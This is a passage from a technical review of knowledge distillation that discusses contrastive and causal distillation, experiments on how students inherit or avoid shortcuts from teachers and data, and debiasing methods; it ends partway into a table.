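Several refinements change which pairs the loss compares. *Multi-level Knowledge Distillation via Knowledge Alignment and Correlation* (2020) argues that drawing mismatched images at random causes sampling bias. For example, two photographs of cows may count as a mismatch, so the loss pushes apart representations that should be similar. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, also found that the choice of mismatched examples is critical when training without a teacher. *Complementary Relation Contrastive Distillation*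 (2021) contrasts relations between images instead of single representations. *Estimating and Maximizing Mutual Information for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) uses a loss that is insensitive to the number of mismatched pairs.

*Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) adds a consistency term to a contrastive loss. Let ℓᵢⱼ be the scaled similarity between the student's representation of image i and the teacher's representation of image j. The contrastive loss raises ℓᵢᵢ relative to the other similarities in row i, but doesn't otherwise determine the similarities between different images. If the student copied the teacher's representations perfectly, ℓ₁₂ and ℓ₂₁ would be equal. With the contrastive loss alone, the student's representation of image 1 might have a similarity of 0.5 to the teacher's representation of image 2, while the student's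 representation of image 2 has a similarity of only 0.1 to the teacher's representation of image 1.

For each image i, the consistency term applies a softmax to row i and another to column i, and measures the KL divergence between the results. It is zero exactly when the table is symmetric. If the two distributions are equal, taking logarithms gives

ℓᵢⱼ − ℓⱼᵢ = cᵢ for every j

where cᵢ depends only on i. Setting j = i shows that cᵢ is zero, so ℓᵢⱼ = ℓⱼᵢ. Symmetry does not prove that the student is a copy, however. If the teacher's vectors have two coordinates and the student reverses the sign of one, the table is still symmetric.

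The consistency term had a small effect. It raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student of ResNet-50 from 65.52% to 66.35%, and that of a WRN-16-2 student by only 0.07 points. Making the scale of the similarities and an added constant learnable raised the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy further, to 67.39%. The constant cancels in both softmaxes, so this second gain must come from the scale.

The full method did worse than Tian and colleagues' on 12 of 13 pairs without soft targets, but better on eight when soft targets were added to both. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki attribute the deficit to their smaller supply of mismatched examples, which come only from the current batch of images. Tian and colleagues' use of labels to choose mismatched examples may matter as much, because Giakoumoglou and Stathaki's method is ahead on three of the five pairs tested against the version that allows any other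 image as a mismatch. It is also faster, taking 8 milliseconds per batch instead of 19.

In the most recent comparison, *Representational Difference Distillation* (Mugisha and Irakiza, 2026), resnet8x4 students were trained on CIFAR-100 with a resnet32x4 teacher. The contrastive student reached 75.45% accuracy and the soft-target student 72.93%. But the correlations between the contrastive student's logits for different classes differed more from the teacher's, by a mean of 0.255 compared with 0.175 for the soft-target student. Tian and colleagues had found the contrastive student's correlations to be closer to the teacher's in a different pair of networks, and had suggested that capturing these correlations explained their method's accuracy. The newer experiment doesn't fit that explanation, though each of its results comes from a single training run.

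Mugisha and Irakiza also tried taking the "matching" representation from a different image, one that is close to the first in the teacher's representation but not in the student's. Accuracy was practically the same, at 75.58%. The gain may therefore not depend on pairing the two networks' representations of the same image, which is the basis of the mutual-information argument.

### Swapping activations between inputs

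Two networks can have identical representations but compute different outputs from them. Suppose the hidden layers of the teacher and student both contain the features (x₁, x₂), but the teacher outputs x₁ and the student outputs x₂. Their hidden layers match on every input, so no measure of similarity between those layers can distinguish the two networks. If x₁ = x₂ throughout the distillation data, their outputs also match on that data.

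We can see the difference by copying a hidden unit's value from one input's run into another's. Suppose we run both networks on (1, 1) but replace the first hidden unit's value with the 3 it has on the input (3, 3). The hidden layer becomes (3, 1) in both networks, but the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 1, although neither input breaks the correlation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, built a training method on such swaps. It adapts interchange intervention training, which, as *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) explains, trains a network to conform to a simpler causal model of a task. Here the student takes the place of the simpler model and must conform to the teacher. Each step works as follows:

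1. Draw two texts, a source and a base.
2. Choose a student layer at random and 30% of the token positions. A fixed alignment gives the corresponding layer or layers of the teacher.
3. Run the teacher on the source and store its activations at those places.
4. Run the teacher on the base, replace the activations at those places with the stored ones, and record its output.
5. Do the same with the student, and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's.

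In one example, the base is "I ate some" followed by a hidden word, and the source is a sentence about water freezing. After the swap, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", so training moves the student towards "pizza".

The teacher was BERT, with 12 layers, and the students had six or three. The students were trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The baseline used the standard DistilBERT losses, which train the student to predict the true words and to match the teacher's outputs and last-layer representations. Causal distillation added the swap loss to these. The table shows averages over 15 runs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

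| Student | Perplexity | GLUE score | Named entities (F1) | Questions answered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, standard | 15.69 | 75.80 | 92.12 | 70.23 |
| Six layers, with swaps | 13.59 | 76.67 | 92.35 | 71.96 |
| Three layers, standard | 29.51 | 67.42 | 88.89 | – |
| Three layers, with swaps | 24.85 | 69.36 | 89.67 | 58.72 |

When training also matched the two networks' last-layer representations during swaps, the six-layer student's GLUE score rose to 77.14. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that this is 97% of the released DistilBERT's score, though DistilBERT trained on 33 times as much text. The standard student in the table already reached 95% of DistilBERT's score without swaps, so the swaps account for little of that efficiency.

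These scores measure skill at language tasks, so they don't show that the student uses its teacher's mechanisms. Each swap also gives the student an additional set of teacher outputs to learn from, which may account for some of the improvement.

Still, the swap loss constrains mechanisms more directly than a similarity loss does, because it depends on how an activation affects the output. A similarity loss can push the student to copy features that the teacher computes but never uses, whereas the swap loss rewards copying a feature only if it affects the teacher's output.

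How much the loss constrains the student depends on which activations are swapped. In the two-feature example, replacing the whole hidden layer would give (3, 3) in both networks, and both would output 3. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replace the whole vector at each chosen token position, so their loss tests how the student combines information from different positions but can't separate features within one vector. Some swaps also produce combinations of activations that no real text would cause, and the teacher's response to these may be arbitrary.

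More recent work applies the same distinction to written reasoning. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares a model whose answer depends on its written rationale with one whose answer depends only on the question. The two can produce the same distribution of questions, rationales and answers, so the text a student is trained on does not identify which kind of model wrote it. Changing the rationale would distinguish them, because only the first model's answer would change. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tested three models distilled on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. They solved more problems than an instruction-tuned model, but the causal structure of their reasoning was no better.

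## A controlled test on data with planted shortcuts

In 2023, Wu, Lubana and colleagues compared three kinds of distillation on data they had built so that they could add or remove each feature. They built their own data because nobody has a list of the features in ordinary photographs and text. The three kinds were matching the teacher's probabilities, matching both its probabilities and its derivatives, and contrastive distillation.

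### Images with three features

Each image in the main experiment contained up to three features that predict the label. The first was a photograph from CIFAR-10. The second was a small grey picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, joined to the photograph. The pairing of classes was fixed, so every cat came with a dress. The third was a box of random pixels, placed on the photograph at a position that depended on the class. The design extends the joined images of Shah and colleagues, which had only two classes and no box.

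Each data set contained one, two or all three of these features, which made seven kinds of data. The teacher's data and the distillation data could each be of any kind, so there were 49 pairings. The two data sets had the same features in 7 pairings, shared some but not all features in 30, and shared none in 12. Wu and colleagues tested every student on all seven kinds of data, which gave 343 accuracies for each loss. They repeated each pairing with three random seeds. All the teachers and students were ResNet-18 networks.

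The students trained only on the teacher's outputs. Every feature in the data predicts the true labels, so a student also trained on those labels could have learned to use the box even if its teacher never had.

### What students learned from the teacher's probabilities

When both data sets contained the box, students learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and neglected the photograph and the clothing. This result is weak evidence that students develop their own mechanisms. As Wu and colleagues note, the teachers trained on these data also relied mainly on the box, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have behaved the same way.

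Pairings are more informative when the distillation data added a feature. Suppose the teacher has learned only the box, and the distillation data contain both the box and the clothing. The student can then reproduce the teacher's answers by using either feature. Wu and colleagues found that students could learn to use the clothing here. A perfect copy of the teacher could only guess from clothing alone, so these students had gained an ability that their teacher lacked.

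Wu and colleagues call this "secondary transfer" and say it is common in ordinary distillation. Their general description refers to a test on the feature that only the teacher's data contained, but their example and explanation both fit the feature that the distillation data added, so the description is probably a mistake.

Only 7 of the 49 pairings can test whether a student picks up the box from a teacher that doesn't use it. In these pairings, the box appears in the distillation data but not in the teacher's training data, and the two data sets share another feature. Students sometimes avoided shortcuts, especially when the distillation data lacked the exact shortcut in the teacher's data.

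### Matching derivatives on the images

Wu and colleagues next added the Jacobian penalty that Srinivas and Fleuret had proposed. The penalty should make a student less likely to use a feature that its teacher doesn't use.

The effect was in this direction but subtle. Students learned less about features found only in the distillation data. They also did better on some tests of features found only in the teacher's data, which suggests that the derivatives passed on part of the teacher's function that its outputs had not.

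Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty improves matching overall, but their KL divergences only partly support this. The divergence between teacher and student fell when the two data sets had the same features but rose when the features differed, which is when an engineer would most want the student to keep the teacher's mechanism.

Many of the differences larger than two standard deviations were in pairings with different features. About 16 of the 343 differences would be that large by chance. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single result.

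One reason for the small effect may be that derivatives describe slight changes to an image, while the tests removed whole features. Another may be the form of the penalty, which compares derivatives of the probabilities rather than the logits. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and z the difference between the logits. Then

∂p/∂xⱼ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xⱼ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. A confident teacher's probabilities therefore barely change in response to small changes in a training image, whichever features the teacher uses. A higher temperature would reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that matching the derivatives of internal activations might also have a clearer effect.

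### Contrastive distillation and its cost

Contrastive distillation produced the lowest KL divergence between teacher and student, even when the colours of the box's pixels, as well as its position, depended on the class. The divergence was highest on test data unlike both the teacher's data and the distillation data.

Students trained this way relied much less on the box when only one of the two data sets contained it. Students still learned to use the box when both did, so contrastive training did not protect them from a shortcut that their teacher also used.

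These students also learned more slowly. All training stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, when contrastive distillation had an accuracy penalty of about 40%. Wu and colleagues did not test longer training, but they expect it to remove the penalty because Beyer and colleagues found that distillation improves with very long training. Longer training might also give the student time to learn the shortcut.

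Slow learning could explain part of the apparent resistance to shortcuts, because a student that has learned little of anything will also score badly when the box is the only clue. Contrastive training reduced accuracy on shortcuts even when the teacher's data, the distillation data and the test all contained them. The main exception was the box, which students learned within the same number of passes if both data sets had it. So slow learning alone doesn't easily explain why they learned so little about the box when only one data set had it. Some of the resistance may be selective, although a student probably needs longer to learn a feature its teacher ignores.

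The low divergence could also result from low confidence. On images where a shortcut leads ordinary students to the wrong class, a student that spreads its probability across the classes can appear closer to the teacher without having learned any of its mechanisms. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.91 and each of the nine other classes 0.01. A student that relies on the shortcut and gives "truck" 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has a KL divergence from the teacher of 4.06. An untrained student that gives every class 0.1 has a divergence of only 1.80.

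### A hard parity beside an easy one

The other experiment used strings of bits, which Wu and colleagues treated as a simple kind of language. A string has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, and even parity otherwise. In the version they illustrate, the input has eight "hard" bits, two "easy" bits and a control signal that selects three of the hard bits. The label is the parity of the selected bits.

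Suppose the hard bits are 10110010 and the control signal selects the first, fourth and seventh. All three are ones, so the label is odd. If the easy bits are 10, their parity is also odd, and a student can get the right answer from them alone. If they are 11, their parity is even, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

With −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1, a parity is a product of bits. The one in the example is

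x₁ · x₄ · x₇

If the bits are random, no single bit or pair of bits is correlated with this product. The network has to find all three, and there are 56 ways to choose three bits out of eight, but only one way to choose two out of two. The difficulty of such problems is well established. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) and *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) also use them to study distillation.

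The teacher learned from data in which only the hard bits predicted the label. In the distillation data, the easy bits also predicted the label in a chosen share of examples. Wu and colleagues then tested students on data with random easy bits and counted the training steps each student needed to reach a given accuracy.

Both types of student, a plain feedforward network and a small transformer, learned the hard parity except when the easy parity matched it in every example. Training took longer as the share of matching examples rose and when the control signal chose among more sets of hard bits.

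Simple arithmetic suggests why. Let s be the share of examples in which the experimenter makes the parities match, and suppose the easy bits are random in the rest. The parities still match by chance in half of those remaining examples, so a student that uses only the easy bits is wrong on (1 − s)/2 of all examples. That is one example in 4 for s = 0.5, one in 20 for s = 0.9, and one in 100 for s = 0.98. For s = 1, the student makes no errors that could push it towards the hard bits.

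Jacobian matching had its clearest benefit in this test. With the penalty, the feedforward students needed fewer steps to learn the hard parity, as long as the shortcut failed on some examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method is useful when the teacher's data are cleaner than the distillation data.

In principle, the derivatives could have identified the hard bits without such examples. The derivative of x₁ · x₄ · x₇ with respect to x₁ is x₄ · x₇, which is never zero when the bits are −1 or 1, while its derivatives with respect to the easy bits are always zero. But a teacher trained only on bits does not have to compute this product for values between −1 and 1. If the teacher is confident, its probabilities may be nearly flat around every training example, so its derivatives would reveal little about which bits it uses.

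### What a decisive repeat would need

Wu and colleagues warn that their results are not general and will vary with the type of data. Their networks were small. In the image experiments, the student always had the same architecture as the teacher, whereas in practice it usually has a different one.

Another weakness of the image tests is that they removed features instead of making them conflict. Lubana and colleagues' experiment showed that a network can do well on images without a box and still follow the box whenever there is one. A student's good score on photographs alone therefore doesn't rule out that it follows the box when one is present.

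A decisive repeat of the experiment would train students with all three losses, using the same teachers, starting weights and distillation data. It would compare the students when they were equally accurate on the features that both data sets share, rather than after the same number of passes through the data. If the contrastive students still relied less on the box, slow learning could not be the reason. Each test image would combine a photograph of one class with a box in the position that marks another. Comparing these students with others trained on labels alone would show how much each network's preference depends on its teacher, and more seeds would make small effects of the Jacobian penalty easier to detect.

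### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in this form, but others have followed Wu and colleagues' suggestion to look for circuits inside the networks. Haskins and Adams compared circuits after distillation, partly because Wu and colleagues had tested only behaviour. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains a Llama model with about one billion parameters to match known circuits in an eight-billion-parameter teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) counts the features a network uses for each input. The averages were about 60 for students, 59 for their teacher and 71 for networks trained without a teacher, although similar counts do not mean the features are the same.

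*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) is the closest later test of planted shortcuts. The teachers were standard ImageNet classifiers, and the students only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. The researchers put a handwritten digit in one corner of some images. The digit matched the kind of bird in the distillation data but was random in the test data. The teachers were at least 97% accurate on the test images, so a student that relied on the digit could not have copied that reliance from its teacher.

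The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 20%. The "Mutual information" method, like contrastive distillation, maximises a bound on the mutual information between the two networks' representations. At each of four layers, SubDistill finds the part of the teacher's activity that matters most for the five birds and trains the student to match it.

| Teacher and student | Images with a digit | Teacher | Outputs only | Mutual information | SubDistill |
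|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | None | 98.0 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| | Half | 97.6 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| | All | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | None | 98.4 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 96.8 |
| | Half | 98.0 | 62.7 | 67.1 | 92.7 |
| | All | 98.4 | 32.0 | 28.4 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | None | 99.6 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| | Half | 99.6 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 92.1 |
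| | All | 99.6 | 24.0 | 28.1 | 58.3 |

The students trained on outputs alone behaved much as Wu and colleagues would predict. With a digit in every image, two of the three did little better than guessing. Chormai and colleagues also replaced the digit or blanked out other parts of the image and measured how the output changed. The students trained on outputs alone and those trained with the mutual-information method responded mainly to the digit, while the SubDistill students responded mainly to the bird.

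Matching representations therefore doesn't always protect a student. The mutual-information method helped when teacher and student were both versions of ResNet-18, but hardly at all in the other two pairs. Wu and colleagues tested contrastive distillation only between identical networks, so it may be less effective between different ones. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025), a study of established image and language data sets, also found that students agreed more with teachers of a similar size.

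The results with digits in half of the images qualify the parity experiment, in which a few examples that broke the shortcut were enough. Half of the birds in the distillation data had no digit, yet the accuracy of the MobileNetV4 student trained on outputs alone fell from 90.0% to 62.7%. Half of the test images also had no digit, so if the student still got 90% of those right, it got only about 35% of the others right. Training on an image without a digit helps the student recognise the bird, but does not penalise it for following the digit in other images. Training on an image with the wrong digit would also penalise it for following the digit.

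SubDistill's advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice. Chormai and Montavon's team developed the method, and the comparison used validation images with random digits to decide when to stop training and how strongly to weight the match between layers. An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut would have no such images. The method that matched only outputs also had no layer weight to tune. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers both situations, using some validation sets in which the planted shortcut is balanced between the classes and others in which it is always present. It advises engineers to first remove the most easily detected shortcuts from the teacher's training data, because these do the most harm.

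## Whether students inherit, amplify or lose shortcuts

In the experiment by Chormai and colleagues, students learned to recognise wading birds by a planted digit that their teachers ignored. That shortcut came from the distillation data. A student can also inherit a shortcut from its teacher, or rely on one because the student is too small to learn the harder feature well.

Different comparisons can help distinguish whether a student's shortcut comes from its teacher, its training data or its size. If it comes from the teacher, replacing only the teacher should change how much the student relies on the shortcut. If it comes from the data, changing the data should alter that reliance even when the teacher stays the same. If it comes from the student's size, a network of the same size trained without a teacher should rely on the shortcut about as much as the student does.

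### Shortcuts from the teacher

Ojha and colleagues found that a student can inherit its teacher's bias. In their test with photographs of faces, a student was fair to different racial groups when trained on its own but unfair after distillation from a biased teacher.

A teacher that raises a student's average accuracy may still lower its accuracy on some groups of inputs. In *Teacher's Pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that distillation can reduce accuracy on classes with few examples, and traced the losses to teacher errors that the students copied and amplified. This fits Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that a student's agreement with its teacher often rises most on the teacher's errors, though part of that rise is a ceiling effect.

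In some experiments, the student does not receive the shortcut as an input, so only the teacher can pass on its effects. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, trained networks to recognise 102 web services from the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. Each service was assigned one of eight values, and the teacher received an extra input that matched the service's value in all or about 90% of the training examples. The teacher therefore learned to rely on this input. The student received only the packet data and the teacher's soft targets.

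Students of these teachers were more overconfident than students of teachers given random extra input. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy was 0.86 percentage points wider, probably because the teacher could partly read the answer from the extra input, which made its soft targets more confident than the packets alone would justify. The shortcut's effect on the students was small and not clearly harmful, since their accuracy did not change and they became slightly better at telling familiar services from unknown ones.

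Abbasi also tested whether students take on anything specific to their own teacher, using two teachers that differed only in their random seed. At a temperature of 4, each student's ranking of traffic by familiarity was closer to its own teacher's than to the other teacher's. The difference in rank correlation was about 0.02, after subtracting the difference already present for an independent student. In a similar comparison between two other teachers, students trained at a temperature of 1 or only on a teacher's top answers showed no such effect.

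The distilled students also seemed to inherit the teacher's weakness at detecting traffic from unknown services. Each network's score is the probability that it rates a random traffic flow from a known service as more familiar than one from an unknown service. When the unknown services were similar to known ones, an independent student scored 0.846, the teacher 0.805 and its distilled student 0.788. But a student trained with label smoothing and no teacher scored 0.795, so soft targets of any kind may cause most of the drop.

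### Why a teacher's systematic errors persist

More data will not remove a systematic error that the student copies from its teacher. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves a version of this for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a large set of computed features. The teacher learns from labelled examples, while the student has only unlabelled inputs, possibly of a different kind. The paper calls the copied error "bias", a term that covers any systematic error, such as smoothing too much, and not only shortcuts.

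The earlier ridge example with a single component shows the problem. The teacher reproduces only a fraction t = s²/(s² + λ) of a component of size c. A student that matches the teacher learns t·c, so its error is

(1 − t)·c

With more inputs, the student matches t·c more closely, but this error stays the same. A penalty on the student's own weights would only shrink its prediction further.

Yamamoto and Wainwright propose that the teacher should predict the student's errors instead of the answers. In each round, the engineer computes the difference between the student's outputs and the labels, retrains the teacher to predict this difference, and uses the teacher's predictions to correct the student. If the student's current value is f, its error is f − c, but the teacher predicts only t·(f − c). The corrected value is

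f − t·(f − c)

The new error is 1 − t times the old one. A student that starts at zero therefore has an error of (1 − t)ᵏ·c after k rounds. With t = 0.5, the error falls to 50% of c after one round, 12.5% after three and 0.1% after ten. The teacher still underestimates the student's remaining error by half in each round, but that error shrinks towards zero.

Real labels contain noise, which repeated correction would eventually fit as well, so the full method also penalises complicated students. With the right penalty, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

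R² · (σ² / (nR²))^(2β / (2α + 1))

Here n is the number of labelled examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and R limits the size of the true function. α and β describe how quickly successive components weaken in the teacher's and the student's inputs. If both are 1, the exponent is 2/3, so a thousand times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 100. No method can achieve a faster rate in this setting. With ordinary matching, the worst-case error never falls below a fixed multiple of R², even with unlimited examples and the best choice of the student's penalty.

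Correcting errors had a less consistent advantage in a test with photographs from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. The teachers were small networks with a layer of 4 or 16 units, which forced them to make systematic errors. The students had to classify pixelated or blurred versions of the photographs. Ordinary matching gave a slightly lower loss on slightly altered images, but correcting errors worked better on strongly altered ones. On blurred images, the advantage of correcting errors was much larger with the 4-unit teacher.

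Correcting errors in this way requires labelled data and retraining the teacher in every round, so someone who has only a finished network cannot do it. It also would not remove every shortcut. If every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass, a student that detects grass makes no errors on those photographs, so the teacher has nothing to correct.

### Shortcuts from the distillation data

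Wu and colleagues' box and parity experiments, like the test with wading birds, showed that the distillation data can teach a student a cue its teacher does not use.

Chormai and colleagues tested two other ways of matching the teacher's internal activity on the wading birds. Attention transfer matches maps of where in the image each layer is active, and VKD matches layers through a restricted linear mapping. Neither reliably protected the students. The table shows accuracy in percent when every image contains a digit. Guessing would give 20%.

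| Teacher and student | Outputs only | Attention transfer | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

VKD and SubDistill both require the mapping between layers to be orthogonal, so it can rotate the features but not stretch them. That restriction alone can't explain why SubDistill did so much better. SubDistill focuses on the activity that matters for the five birds, which may make it harder for the student to use the digit instead.

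For the ResNet-18 pair, the researchers also plotted the features just before the final layer, placing images with similar features close together. The teacher's and the SubDistill student's features grouped the images by bird, while those of the student trained on outputs alone grouped them mainly by digit.

Distilled language models can fail in a similar way without a planted shortcut. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled a small DeBERTa model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The answer is often "yes" when the two sentences share many words. The student classified 82.0% of new MNLI pairs correctly but only 52.3% of pairs in HANS, a test set where shared words are misleading and guessing gives 50%. Every student in the main comparison had a teacher, so the result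 does not show whether a student trained without one would have done better.

### Shortcuts from limited capacity

Abbasi did include independent students in another experiment, in which both teacher and student received the extra input. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the student 101,000. After training, Abbasi tested each network once with the matching value and once with a wrong one. The difference in macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each class equal weight, shows how much the network relied on the shortcut. The table gives averages over three seeds. Its first column is the share of training examples in which Abbasi set the extra input to the matching value. The remaining examples had a random value, which matched by chance one time in eight.

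| Matching value set | Teacher | Independent student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

When the shortcut was imperfect, both students relied on it nearly twice as much as the teacher did. Distillation did not clearly add to this. Compared with the independent student, the distilled one relied on the shortcut slightly more at 90% and less at 100%, where its score was about halfway between the independent student's and the teacher's. Before seeing the results, Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance at these two levels, but the distilled student's reliance was on average 0.032 lower than the independent student's. Three seeds are too few to rule out a small increase at 90%.

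Abbasi attributes the extra reliance to the students' size. Small networks make more mistakes on the packets alone, so a clue that narrows down the answer is more useful to them. In Marty and colleagues' terms, the harder features waste more bits per example in a small network, which reduces the benefit of giving up the shortcut. But this experiment compared only two network sizes, and the teacher and student also differed in design, so size may not be the whole explanation.

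### Distilling models trained to avoid shortcuts

Cheng and colleagues asked whether a teacher trained to avoid shortcuts passes on that ability. They used four established data sets:

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Decide whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender | Worst-scoring group |
| Waterbirds | Distinguish land birds from water birds | Background | Worst-scoring group |
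| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another | Shared words, negation | HANS |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | Shared words | PAWS |

Each group in the image tests combines a label with a shortcut, such as water birds on land. PAWS, like HANS, contains difficult sentence pairs in which shared words don't reliably predict the label.

The study covers ordinary training and eight debiasing methods, which are meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One image method retrains only the last layer, on data in which all groups are equally common. Several text methods first train a deliberately biased model, such as one that reads only the second sentence. They then multiply its probabilities by the main model's during training, so that the main model learns less from examples the biased model already gets right.

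Cheng and colleagues applied these methods to BERT and T5 language models and to ResNet and ViT image models, each in five sizes and with three seeds. They distilled larger models into smaller ones and used the same debiasing method on the students. For comparison, they trained students of every size without a teacher.

On average, teachers scored 5.1 points higher than their students on data like the training data and 7.3 points higher on the shortcut tests. Students also agreed with large teachers less often on the shortcut tests than on data like the training data. They were sometimes right where the teacher was wrong, but not often enough to close the gap.

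The study also reports that the gap between familiar data and shortcut tests was 12.7 points larger for students than for teachers, but this doesn't fit the other two averages. Losing 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 on shortcut tests would widen the gap by only 2.2 points. Even if the averages ignore the sign of each difference, the gap could not change by more than their sum, 12.4 points. It is safer to conclude that students lost somewhat more on the shortcut tests than on familiar data.

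Students did best with teachers close to their own size. With ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Agreement between the smallest students and their teachers also fell as the teachers got larger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a much larger teacher may exceed what the student can learn, and that debiasing and distillation may be hard to optimise together.

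### What changed inside the students

Cheng and colleagues suspected that students fail on the shortcut tests because their attention patterns differ from their teachers'. They looked for internal differences by comparing layers with centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers on familiar data, but the middle and late layers matched less well on the shortcut tests.

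The score shows where the two networks' representations diverge, but it doesn't directly compare their attention patterns. It also can't explain the divergence. The middle layers could differ because the student uses a shortcut or because it hasn't learned to handle the harder examples.

The researchers then estimated how much each attention head and MLP block contributes to the logit. In the teacher, the attention heads had a moderate positive effect throughout. In the distilled student the effect was negative, which they attribute to distillation. But the heads of students trained without a teacher also had a negative effect, so the change may reflect the smaller model. The two kinds of student differed more clearly in their use of MLP blocks. Distilled students relied more on these blocks, while the others relied mainly on the last one.

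### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation can make students more biased, whereas Abbasi found that it did not increase reliance on a shortcut. The findings differ partly because Cheng and colleagues compare a small student with a large teacher, and the student may do worse because it is small. By that comparison, Abbasi's distilled student would also seem more biased, since its reliance on the shortcut was 0.196 and the teacher's was 0.103.

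Cheng and colleagues compared students of the same size trained with and without a teacher. The students' accuracy on the shortcut tests differed by 0.7 points on average. For language models, the difference stayed within about one point. Distillation slightly improved accuracy on familiar data but hardly changed it on the shortcut tests, so the gap between the two widened. Abbasi's result was similar.

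The image results are harder to reconcile. Students trained without a teacher scored higher on the worst group than distilled students in 13 of 15 combinations of teacher and student size, by up to 7.5 points. Student size can't explain the gap, because each comparison used students of the same size.

One possible reason is that distillation works against the debiasing method. Suppose a biased text model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives 0.9, so the gradient that raises the student's logit is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. If the teacher also gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, an ordinary distillation term adds a gradient of 0.4 at temperature 1. The student then learns strongly from an example whose influence the debiasing method was meant to reduce. The small differences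 on text suggest that this conflict did little harm there, but something similar may have happened with images. It could not have affected Abbasi's students, which were trained without a debiasing method.

The two studies also measure different things. Abbasi's test changes only the planted input, so a drop in score must come from the shortcut. A low score on HANS or on water birds photographed on land may also mean that the student finds those examples hard for other reasons.

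### Reusing the teacher's last layer

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, found that biased distillation data can produce a biased student even when the teacher is debiased. Their method builds on the observation that the last layer has an especially large effect on whether a network relies on a shortcut. It copies the teacher's last layer into the student, then trains the student's other layers to produce features suited to that layer. It also gives some examples more weight to counteract the bias in the data, without needing extensive labels for the shortcut. The resulting students consistently did better on the worst-performing group than students trained with the comparison methods.

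The copied layer protects the student only if the student's features represent the same things as the teacher's. If every cow in the data stands on grass, the student can produce the teacher's "cow" features by detecting grass, and the copied layer will treat them as a cow. The weighting therefore matters, but it can help only if some examples break the shortcut, such as cows that aren't on grass.

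### Weighting by early-layer confidence

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023), Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues automatically look for examples that contradict a shortcut. They add a small classifier to an early layer of the network, where simple features are likely to dominate. An example that this classifier misclassifies with high confidence probably contradicts a shortcut. They use these errors to adjust the weight of the distillation loss on each example, and report better accuracy both on disadvantaged groups and overall.

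For example, an early layer might confidently classify a cow on a beach as a camel because of the sand. A higher weight on that photograph would push the student to learn the cow's shape. The method needs true labels to identify the early layer's mistakes. It would not help with the wading birds when every image had a matching digit, because an early classifier that relied on the digit would always be right.

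### Better data, repeated distillation and teacher weights

Cheng and colleagues tested three changes to the usual procedure:

- **Better data.** For text, they trained both teacher and student on generated examples that had been filtered to remove shortcuts. For images, they used data in which every group was equally common.
- **Repeated distillation.** They distilled the largest model into the next largest, then used that student as the teacher of a smaller one, and so on.
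- **Teacher weights.** They started the student from the teacher's weights, or from the teacher's first few layers if the student was smaller.

The table shows the average difference between teacher and student in points.

| Method | Familiar data | Shortcut tests | Reported change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
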